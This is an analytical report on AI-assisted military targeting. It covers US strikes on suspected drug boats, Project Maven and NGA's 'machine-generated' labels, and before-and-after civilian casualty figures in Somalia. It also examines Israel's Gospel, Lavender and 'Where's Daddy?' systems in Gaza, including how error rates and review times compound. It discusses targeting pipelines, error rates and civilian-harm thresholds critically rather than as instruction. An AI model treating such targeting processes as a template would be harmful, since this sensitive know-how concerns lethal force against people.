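The official account of the strikes of 16 February 2026 can be compared with reports from onshore, which is rarely possible. Southern Command said it had killed four men on each of two boats in the eastern Pacific. The Mexican newspaper *La Jornada* found two coastal communities that had lost eight men between them that day, matching the announced total. Residents said the men had been carrying petrol to supply "you-know-who". If they were right, the boats were on a smuggling route and helping smugglers, but were not necessarily carrying drugs. A system that relied on routes and contacts would have had trouble distinguishing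 them from drug boats. The command's phrase "engaged in narco-trafficking operations" could arguably cover them too.

This evidence does not come from a random sample. Journalists have at least partly identified only a few dozen of the dead. Relatives have reasons to play down what a man was doing, and the families of committed traffickers are probably the least likely to talk. Most of the officials whom The Intercept interviewed believed that the boats were involved in some kind of illicit trafficking. Reporting from onshore mostly supports their view of the boats but contradicts the government's description of the men aboard as terrorists.

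The attack on an Ecuadorian fishing boat, *La Negra Francisca Duarte II*, would be a much clearer error if the United States was responsible. Rios, in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*, describes the crew's claim that two small drones carrying explosives hit the boat on 17 March 2026, hours after Ecuador's navy had searched it and cleared the crew. They say that American personnel then detained them. All of them survived, and they sued the US government in November. The Defense Department has denied involvement. Human Rights Watch found satellite evidence of a fire near the boat's last known position, but IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026) reports that the group could not establish who had launched the drones.

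### Fewer boats, or boats elsewhere

In March 2026 Joseph Humire, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that movements of drug vessels had fallen by 20% in the Caribbean and 25% in the eastern Pacific. A year into the campaign, officials claimed much larger reductions of 60% in the eastern Caribbean and nearly 50% in "key areas" of the eastern Pacific, according to Seapower's *Officials Provide Progress Update on Operation Southern Spear*. Southern Command has not published the measures behind such figures.

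Some of the decline is probably real. InSight Crime also found that traffickers were using far fewer fast boats off Venezuela. A police chief in Ecuador said criminal groups had to pay boat crews more than twice as much as before, which is good evidence that the strikes frighten people. But counting boats on the known routes can miss traffic that has moved elsewhere, as could counting trucks on the known roads of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Donovan told Congress that some of the traffic had moved further west into the Pacific or switched to aircraft and shipping containers, though he could not give percentages. Humire said traffickers had also shifted east, through Guyana and into Suriname.

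Cocaine prices and seizures give no sign of a shortage in the United States since the strikes began. A shortage should have raised prices, but in May 2026 a gram still cost between $60 and $100 in many American cities, about the same as before the strikes. US border officials seized 56,629 pounds of cocaine in the ten months before the campaign and 57,688 pounds in the ten months after it began, an increase of 2%. Neither measure is conclusive. Seizures depend partly on how hard officials look, and Walsh and Isacson (2026) pointed out in *The “boat strikes” are still happening* that much of the data on drug markets arrives months or years late.

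Isacson and Walsh also calculated that if each of the 67 boats had carried a tonne of cocaine, which they think unlikely, the strikes would have destroyed 1.8% of a year's world production. Any larger effect would have to come from deterrence. Donovan told senators that "the boat strikes aren't the answer" and that they were probably not the most effective tool he had.

### War or law enforcement

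Trump has said that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. The fullest legal argument for this is in a secret memo that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel signed on 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. According to press reports, which mostly cite unnamed officials, the department's lawyers argue that the groups on the secret list are trying to kill Americans and destabilise allied governments, and that they sell drugs to pay for this war. By this reasoning, the drugs are a lawful military target, and anyone who dies with them is an enemy casualty or collateral damage. The US command made the same argument about money to justify bombing drug laboratories in Afghanistan, but there the United States was already fighting the Taliban.

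Critics deny that there is any war. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires prolonged, intense violence between the government and an organised armed group, and the cartels have not fought the United States in any sustained way. Isacson and Walsh argue that the memo reverses the motive, because most of these groups use violence to protect their profits. They accept that the government's description may fit Colombian guerrillas such as the ELN, who sell drugs to fund a political struggle. Even John Yoo, who wrote the Bush administration's memos defending harsh interrogation, said that there has to be "a line between crime and war". A senior military lawyer under Donovan's predecessor at Southern Command also thought the strikes were illegal, but higher-ranking officials overruled the lawyer.

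If the critics are right that there is no armed conflict, better intelligence would not make the strikes lawful. A state may then kill someone only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, and a man driving a boat full of cocaine is not such a threat, even if analysts are certain about the cocaine. If the administration is right that there is an armed conflict, forces may attack on reasonable certainty, and the quality of the intelligence becomes the main legal question. If the target is the cocaine, as the memo reportedly holds, it is odd that evidence of cocaine is not one of the three criteria. If the target is the crew, the case depends on what "affiliate" means.

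The administration also maintains that this armed conflict does not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to get approval from Congress within 60 days. It argues that the strikes do not put American troops in danger. Attempts in both houses of Congress to stop the campaign failed in late 2025, by 48 to 51 in the Senate and 210 to 216 in the House.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's Inspector General announced a narrow review. It will examine whether the military followed the six phases of its targeting cycle, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026). The courts may have to decide whether the strikes were legal. The families of Joseph and Samaroo sued the government in Boston in January 2026, but the administration insists that judges have no power to review its finding that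 an armed conflict exists.

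## Project Maven and intelligence produced without an analyst

The Pentagon will not say whether software helped it find the boats it destroyed, but journalists have learned more about its software from other campaigns. Much of that software comes from Project Maven, which the Defense Department launched in April 2017 because its drones and satellites were collecting more images than analysts could review. At first Maven labelled objects in drone video. Its successors can process thousands of potential targets a day, and the agency that runs one of them now circulates some intelligence that no analyst has worked on.

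Maven detects objects such as vehicles and gives their locations. A force may then attack the location or use it as evidence about whoever is there. A 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha targeted a vehicle that seems to have drawn suspicion because it was driving close to an American raid.

### From labelled video to proposed targets

Developers train a model like Maven's on images in which people have marked the objects. They trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. US forces began using the models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

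The project's chief was a Marine colonel named Drew Cukor. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed him every week for a year for her book *Project Maven*, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor was an intelligence officer infuriated by poor record-keeping about roadside bombs. He wanted to save analysts time, but also to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to the people running operations. This shortens the path from a detection to a strike, but it leaves out the people most likely to notice that someone has misread an image.

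Google, the project's first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In 2022 the Pentagon split the project between two offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took the part that works on images and video, now called NGA Maven. The Pentagon's digital and AI office kept the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed this office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Earlier in 2026 the deputy defense secretary had announced that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the military's plans and budget.

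The table below shows roughly how the two systems divide the four tasks of automation. It draws on NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) and Manson's interviews.

| Task | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | NGA Maven finds, classifies and tracks objects in images and video, and alerts analysts to unusual activity | Labels training images, corrects the models and may check what they find |
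| Combining sources | Maven Smart System puts satellite intelligence, reports from friendly units, social media posts and other data into one display | Chooses which data to see and can add new tools for displaying them |
| Recommending a target | Maven Smart System shows potential targets | Accepts or dismisses each one |
| Approving an attack | Speeds up the steps before the decision | The commander decides, according to the US military |

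The second row leaves out the hardest part of intelligence fusion, which is working out whether two reports are independent and whether they concern the same truck. Shabibi describes Maven as software meant to fuse feeds, analyse patterns of life and track targets, which suggests that it does some of this matching itself.

NGA is also automating pattern-of-life analysis through ASPEN, a five-year programme that began in May 2023. ASPEN is supposed to monitor "known behaviors at known locations" and search for "unknown behaviors at unknown locations". The first task is fairly manageable. If analysts have watched an airbase for years, software can compare today's aircraft with the record and report a change. For the second task, the software has no list of places or description of what to look for, so it can do little more than report what is unusual, and most unusual things are innocent. NGA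 intends ASPEN to warn of events such as a coming missile launch, where a false alarm may waste only an analyst's afternoon, but the same alert would be far more dangerous if it went to someone choosing targets.

### Five thousand targets a day

Computer vision, the kind of AI that recognises objects in images, can extract little from a written report. Large language models can read and summarise text, and the military has added some, including Anthropic's Claude, to the Maven Smart System. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's statement that more than 179 data feeds now flow into the system. By her account, it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the language models were added and can process 5,000 with them.

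This figure measures capacity, and it does not show how many of the targets are genuine or how many are attacked. But a fivefold increase means more work for the people who check them. Suppose an officer spends five minutes on each proposed target. Checking 1,000 targets a day would take about ten officers working eight-hour shifts, and checking 5,000 would take about 52. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, the number of wrong ones rises from 50 a day to 250, even though the software is no less accurate. A headquarters that does not add another 42 officers has to check each target faster or leave some unchecked.

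Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, then came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and he may not have been careless, since someone who has checked 50 suggestions and found 49 of them good has a reason to look less closely at the next one. But once he looks less closely, his clicks are no longer evidence that the suggestions are right. If developers treat each click as confirmation when they retrain the software, they will train it on its own mistakes as if they were correct answers.

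The military's case for speed is that a mobile missile launcher may drive away while a slow headquarters is still writing up the request to attack it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in May 2025 that one targeting cell using NGA Maven in an exercise had cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. He also said that a team of 20 at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the two Maven systems, had matched or exceeded the performance of the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military has long considered that cell its benchmark for efficiency. In the recent Iran campaign, US Central Command said that AI had sometimes reduced the time a task took from hours or days to seconds.

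If software finds the trucks, analysts can spend their time on the doubtful ones. But commanders may prefer to use that time for more targets, and the Army seems inclined to do so. Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a team of 20 divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to dismiss a tractor, but it is very little in which to find out whether a farmhouse is a command post.

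Exercises could show whether such quick decisions are correct, because the organisers know what every target is. A useful report would include how many decoys and civilian vehicles the 20 people accepted as targets, and how the 2,000 would have done on the same test. Whitworth's published remarks give only the time and the number of staff.

### "No human hands"

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA had begun to put a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", on products made with AI. GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, comes from images and other data about locations. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him as saying that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know when a product "has not been touched by human hands", so that they could ask further questions and understand the risk. Whitworth suggested that no other US intelligence agency routinely used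 such a label.

The label is more specific than Whitworth's description of it, because it includes a matrix that shows which steps a machine carried out. He named two of those steps, exploitation (working out what an image shows) and dissemination (sending the result to its readers). If only dissemination was automatic, an analyst still interpreted the image. If only exploitation was automatic, a person had a chance to stop the product before it went out. If both were automatic, the intelligence is entirely machine-generated, and the reader is the first person who can question it.

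Software also fills in the label, using information in the product. NGA did not release the template or its full wording, and nothing Whitworth said suggests that the template includes an error rate. A commander may therefore learn that a machine identified four missile launchers, but not how often it mistakes fuel tankers for launchers.

The label could be most useful for preventing double counting. NGA feeds Maven's detections into many other platforms, so an officer might see a detection on one screen and a report based on it on another, and the two would look like separate sources. A label that stayed attached to both would show their common origin. But if someone typed the result into an ordinary report without the label, readers could mistake a machine-generated detection for an analyst's finding.

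Whitworth still thought that people should check some of the results. He called for "AI humility" in warning, targeting and the safety of navigation, where a model may need to accept "that a human needs to double check". In all three, someone may act on a mistake before anyone can correct it. He also wanted the agency's most experienced analysts, some with more than 40 years' service, to coach the models, because those analysts have an intuition for the work. They presumably developed it by looking at many images, a task that NGA is handing over to machines.

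Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp succeeded Whitworth in November 2025. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that she told a conference in May 2026 that NGA was finishing a framework for AI, its "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization". She had also set up an office to bring in commercial technology faster. The framework will cover AI use throughout the intelligence cycle, along with acquisition, partnerships and governance, according to Developments Today's *The NGA is preparing a formal roadmap for artificial intelligence*. Whitworth had said only that a model "may" need a human check, so the important question for targeting is whether the framework will require one.

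Bredenkamp has a strong argument for more automation. Bredenkamp told Congress that the amount of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (*LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*). The agency has just over 15,000 specialists (NGA, 2026), and if that number stays the same, each will have more than three times as much data to examine.

In July 2026 NGA also asked companies for AI that can detect changes worldwide and help keep its basic geographic data current (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). Such software might catch some out-of-date target folders, since a new gate or a playground could prompt an analyst to ask who uses a building now. It would miss a change of use that left the outside of the building the same.

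### How accurate is Maven?

NGA says Maven has improved its models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures and does not say which objects it tested, in what terrain, or against which analysts. The claim may well be true for some tasks, because a model processes the thousandth image the same way as the first, while an analyst becomes less careful by the end of a night shift.

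The first models were much worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites figures from Manson's book that put detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures are hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy. If accuracy means the share of real trucks that the model found, it missed more than 70 of every 100, and an analyst relying on it would overlook targets. If it means the share of detections that were correct, more than 70 of every 100 "trucks" were something else, and the analyst would waste time on rocks and sheds or might even mistake them for targets.

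The figures show how much a model's performance can depend on where it is used, but they describe software from the project's early years and are not evidence about the current models. Since then NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling images, and has launched a pilot programme to set a standard for testing whether computer vision models are reliable.

The military can argue that software improves accuracy even if it is no better than a careful analyst, because there is so much data that often nobody would otherwise look at an image. Manson says that in the wars after 2001 the United States had enormous firepower but "couldn't always put it in the right place", and Maven's founders hoped that better information would fix this. Better software should reduce some kinds of error. For example, NGA wants it to work out the exact location of each detection, which could prevent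 mistakes like the chart error that caused B-52s to miss a road in Laos by 1,600 feet. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

But NGA's claim is about detecting, classifying and tracking objects. A model could detect vehicles better than any analyst without being able to identify the people inside them.

### The vehicle near Barisha

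In October 2019 US special forces raided a compound near Barisha, in north-western Syria, where the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, was living. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Maven's role remained secret until Manson's book came out in 2026.

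Shabibi connects the detection with Barakat, who told his story to NPR in 2019. Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, said that he and two friends were driving home from a day's work at an olive press when helicopters attacked them. They were about 300 metres from the raid. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

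Maven succeeded at detection, because it found a vehicle on the road that people had missed. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software judged whether the men in it were fighters. The commander had to decide that during a raid, when a carload of Islamic State fighters could have attacked the soldiers on the ground. Any vehicle on that road might have been coming to help al-Baghdadi, or it might have belonged to a local resident. If Maven had not detected this one, the three men would probably have driven on. In that sense the software contributed to the attack, even though it detected the vehicle correctly.

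Later inquiries have not settled who the men were. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven may have saved American lives if the military was right about the men, but if Barakat was telling the truth, better detection allowed a commander to make a mistake he could not otherwise have made.

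### Before and after Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes attacks more or less accurate in general. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, investigates this question by comparing strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. The targets were mainly suspected members of al-Shabaab, an insurgent group, rather than places. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

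| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 are due to whatever made individual strikes deadlier.

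Even the change in individual strikes could be due to chance. The proportions in the last row correspond to about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones. If the strikes were independent and the underlying risk had not changed, a difference this large would still occur about one time in four.

The timing suggests that Maven was not the main cause of the rise in strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on 19 December 2017 that strikes in Somalia and Yemen had jumped that year. It later counted at least 161 in the two countries during President Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that first year. It could still have contributed to the rise by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes. The extra deaths would then be partly due to Maven, even if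 no single strike was less accurate.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reports that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that a target previously also had to pose a threat to the United States. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) could now attack anyone it judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, with less vetting by other agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

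The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes a source who had worked on strikes in Afghanistan and Africa. He said a strike in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, such as whether civilians were absent. There were fewer checks in Africa, and he never worked out what the standard in Somalia was. General Thomas Waldhauser, who then led AFRICOM, said the looser rules let his forces attack targets faster. Fewer checks and looser rules could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even if software played no part.

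The comparison cannot separate these effects, so it does not show whether Maven raised or lowered deaths per strike. If the looser rules alone would have doubled deaths per strike, the observed rise of about a third would mean that Maven had cut them by a third. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to people who claim that it did. He also acknowledges the other causes and writes that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

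The casualty counts are uncertain too. Airwars compiles them from local and international news, military statements, social media and other sources. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) found that AFRICOM had claimed only 245 of 329 likely American strikes in Airwars' records. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts its lower estimate at 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only those that US forces have confirmed or for which it rates the reporting as fair. *Back Again* gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so it presumably includes some weaker reports. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths since 2007, but their count is no more reliable, since experts told The Intercept that the looser standards may have led the military to class more dead civilians as combatants.

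Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of whether a force hit the right target. On 28 September 2016, before Maven reached Somalia, an American strike there killed up to 22 members of friendly forces, a very serious error that a count of civilian deaths would leave out. If the software correctly identified an al-Shabaab commander and the strike on him also killed his neighbours, their deaths would count against the software.

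The nine months between the change of rules and Maven's arrival offer a better comparison, because the looser rules were already in force but the software was not. The study combines those months with 15 months under the stricter rules to form its pre-Maven period. Comparing only the nine months with the two years that followed would remove much of the effect of the 2017 rule change, though the number of strikes would be small. A Pentagon list of the strikes that used Maven would help more. Even then, those strikes could look worse than the rest simply because officers used the software mainly for the hardest cases.

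## Software that proposes buildings as targets in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers have used software that proposes which buildings to bomb. Most of the public evidence about Maven, by contrast, concerns finding vehicles and speeding up work at headquarters. Outsiders know about the Israeli software mainly from officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, and from the replies of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The most detailed accounts concern the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

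Human Rights Watch (2024) describes three separate tools that discussions of this software often merge. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" purportedly determines when a listed person is at a particular place, so that forces can attack him there.

The Gospel can propose a building, such as a weapons store, as a target in its own right, but officers who use Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" together are targeting a man. They choose the house where his family sleeps because they expect to find him there. The house becomes a target because of its link to him, whereas in Kabul a car came under suspicion because of its link to a house.

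The Gospel also recommends attacks on the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023. Sophia Goodfriend, who had her own sources, wrote in the London Review of Books that Lavender picks out people and the Gospel is meant to work out where they live, store weapons or plan operations.

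### Half a floor

The IDF has not published what data the Gospel uses or how it ranks buildings. According to an official explanation from June 2024, summarised in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the Gospel combines intelligence and directs analysts towards objects that may be connected to armed groups.

A potential connection to Hamas is a weak test for choosing targets in Gaza. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that "there is no building that does not have something of Hamas in it". Another source recalled that in earlier operations his superiors asked for high-rises with half a floor that analysts could attribute to Hamas. If such connections are nearly everywhere, software that looks for them will find many and usually be right. But that accuracy is little evidence that a building contributes to the fighting, or that the advantage of destroying it justifies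 bringing down the parts not attributed to Hamas.

The officers called such high-rises and public buildings "power targets" and said the military bombed them largely to pressure civilians. The IDF counted 1,329 of them among the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said each of these attacks had a legitimate military target. No published account shows how many of the buildings the Gospel had proposed.

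Some analysts doubt that the software is as capable as the officers' descriptions suggest. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by RUSI, a defence institute in London, judged such a sophisticated and autonomous system unlikely. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledged that the reports about Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and judged that Israel had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. It added that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

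A report on the 2021 fighting by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank in Washington, found that the Gospel lacked data on what wasn't a target, because the military had discarded its intelligence on places that analysts had examined and rejected. Developers need those examples to train the software to recognize buildings that aren't targets, and to test whether it can. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

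### From a name to a house

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock, who studies international law, and Rehak, a computer scientist, say they believe Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one. They say the military can set a threshold above which people become targets. Lowering the threshold produces more names, but the added people are those the software rates as less likely to have such ties.

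Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software examples of known members and leave everyone else unlabelled. The software learns what the known members have in common and scores other people by their resemblance to them. This is convenient when nobody has a list of confirmed civilians, but it makes mistakes hard to find. An unlabelled man with a high score might be a member whom analysts had missed or a civilian with similar habits, and developers cannot tell which from the training data. To turn resemblance into a probability, they also have to estimate the base rate, which here is the share of unlabelled people who are members.

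Human Rights Watch found that Israeli military publications described methods of linking people to armed groups through social connections, shared chat groups, or repeated changes of phone or address. These signs can be badly misleading in a war because displaced civilians may show them too. By November 2023, some 1.7 million people in Gaza had left their homes, and many must have borrowed phones and moved several times.

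Six intelligence officers told +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes +972's statement that the military knew the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases, which would be up to about 3,700 people. The 10% figure reportedly comes from the military's own check of a sample, and nobody outside the military has audited it.

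The 10% error rate looks optimistic beside another Israeli estimate, that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90% of the marked people belonged to an armed group, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300 members, more than the estimated total for Hamas. Islamic Jihad's members could account for the difference, but unless that group was large or the estimate for Hamas was too low, Lavender would have had to find nearly every member of both. Alternatively, the people who checked the sample may have defined membership broadly.

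The September 2026 documentary *NAZA* gives a higher error rate. According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, an interviewee in the film who seems to have helped develop the system says it had a 15% margin of error and attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The number of phone numbers is not directly comparable to the 37,000 people, because one person may have several phones.

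+972 Magazine reported that after Lavender marked a man, its output went into "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people to their homes. Reuters' *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* reports that officers told the film's directors that hearing "daddy's home" on a child's hacked phone was enough to trigger an attack. The Times of Israel complains that the film never makes clear whether "Where's Daddy?" is a system or a procedure. In an extract in Longreads (2024), an officer said that the military bombed Hamas members at home "as a first option" and didn't wait until they were in a military building.

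Each step in this sequence can add errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the marked men are members, that the file gives the right house for 90% of them, and that a man is inside 80% of the time when the bomb lands. If these are independent, about 65% of attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) will hit a member and the other 35% will hit a household without one, even though 90% of the men on the list are members.

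There is some evidence that targeted men were often away when their homes were attacked. An officer quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) said that it had happened "many times that we attacked a house, but the person wasn't even home". On 10 October 2023, an attack on an apartment building in the Sheikh Radwan district of Gaza City killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) includes a soldier's account of a bomb that killed a man's two daughters after he had gone out and left his phone behind.

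### From data to strike

In September 2026, an Israeli military source told JNS that the IDF approves an attack in five stages (*‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*). The table compares this and other official statements with the anonymous officers' accounts.

| Step | Officers' accounts | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Hacked phones and other surveillance on a huge scale | Intercepted signals, human sources and other intelligence |
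| Recommending | The Gospel proposes sites and Lavender marks people | The tools help analysts, and inclusion in Lavender does not make anyone a target |
| Checking | A person looks over each proposed site, but need not take long; about 20 seconds for a person marked by Lavender | Analysts investigate independently, then a separate intelligence officer verifies the data |
| Approving | Officers could attack if the expected civilian deaths were within a set limit | Planners and legal advisers review the attack, and an operational commander decides |
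| Attacking | Sometimes nobody checked in real time that the man was inside | Commanders can reconsider when new information arrives |

The 20-second figure comes from officers who worked with Lavender, and it does not show how long anyone spent on a building the Gospel proposed. Truthdig reports that officers used the time only to check that the marked person was male. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

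The military says interviewees usually saw only the early stages and misunderstood the rest. This may well be true of some of them, though the film's directors say their sources included people who took part in final authorisations. The objection also matters less if the dispute is about who the target was, because lawyers and commanders who receive a finished file can rarely re-examine the identification.

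The official statements require independent investigation but do not say how different its evidence must be from what the software used. An analyst who looks up the same phone contacts that raised a man's Lavender score has added no evidence.

### When targets stop running out

In earlier operations, the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day. Intelligence officers told +972 that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The magazine's figures for each operation give the following daily rates.

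| Operation in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The rate was highest in the first five days of the 2023 campaign, at about 537 targets a day, and fell only to about 410 a day over the next 30 days. Software that kept producing new targets would explain why the rate did not fall further, but so would a looser definition of a target, or the ground invasion, which gave aircraft many more enemy positions to attack.

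Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until early 2023, gave the best-known figure for the software's output. He said that the military used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in 2021 its new AI-based targeting division produced 100 a day. That rate would give 1,100 targets over that year's 11 days of fighting, but reportedly only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel attacked came from the Gospel. Kochavi may have been including proposals that Israel never attacked, or counting the whole division's output rather than the Gospel's alone.

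A 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, identified as the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, called for machines that could quickly process huge amounts of data. Abraham's investigation, as republished by Progressive Hub, quotes the book on a "human bottleneck" both in locating new targets and in deciding to approve them. Software eases the bottleneck in locating targets but worsens the one in approving them, because every extra proposal also needs a decision.

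One officer could review all 37,000 people on the Lavender list in 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, or in 771 shifts at ten minutes each. For buildings, an hour's investigation of each of the 429 targets attacked per day would occupy 54 analysts, which may be possible for a division with hundreds of staff. But that hour would have to include finding out who used the building and who lived there, and analysts would also need time for proposals they rejected.

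The analysts' superiors may not have wanted them to spend time checking whether a building was harmless. "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate," one member of the division told +972. By that measure, analysts get no credit for ruling a building out.

The pressure apparently came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as well. The Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea reported that on 9 October 2023 the IDF's chief of staff told Netanyahu that his forces had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. When told there was not enough intelligence for that, he answered, "I'm not interested in targets. Take down houses," according to *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*. That article gives 1,500 as a daily figure, but it was more likely the total for the first 48 hours, because two days at that rate would exceed the 2,687 targets the IDF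 reported for five days.

### The number in the file

Each target file for a private home included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. An officer told +972 that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", he and his colleagues could attack any target if the attack was expected to kill five civilians or fewer. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that a home with an estimate of five would have been approved then only if a senior Hamas commander lived there, and not always even in that case.

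The limits on risk to civilians rose sharply after Hamas's attack. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that an order dating from 1 pm on 7 October let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each attack. A separate limit of 500 civilians a day lasted only a few days. Senior commanders sometimes approved attacks that they knew could kill more than 100 people.

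The IDF acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but says the thresholds determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. In its ten-page reply to *NAZA*, which Fabian reported in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, the IDF said its directives "have never granted automatic authorization" for attacks that endangered a fixed number of civilians.

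The two accounts could describe the same order. An order that lets a mid-ranking officer approve anything up to 20 is formally a rule about rank, but it works as a permission if he approves nearly everything below that number. Knowing what share of the proposals under the threshold officers refused would help to settle the matter. The military says it cancelled or rejected "numerous" attacks because of the risk to civilians, but it has not published that share.

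A threshold also protects people only if the estimate of civilian deaths is accurate. IMEMC's list of faults in the process that Abraham described includes software that miscounted the civilians in each household. With so many people displaced, a house that normally held six might hold 20. The estimates in the files on high-rises may have been even less accurate. An officer familiar with earlier operations said that nobody who compiled these files worried about civilian deaths, because the military would empty the building first and the number "would always be zero". +972 found that the air force destroyed at least two residential high-rises without warning in October 2023. If it used such files for attacks like these, the estimate of zero relied on an evacuation that the military had not carried out.

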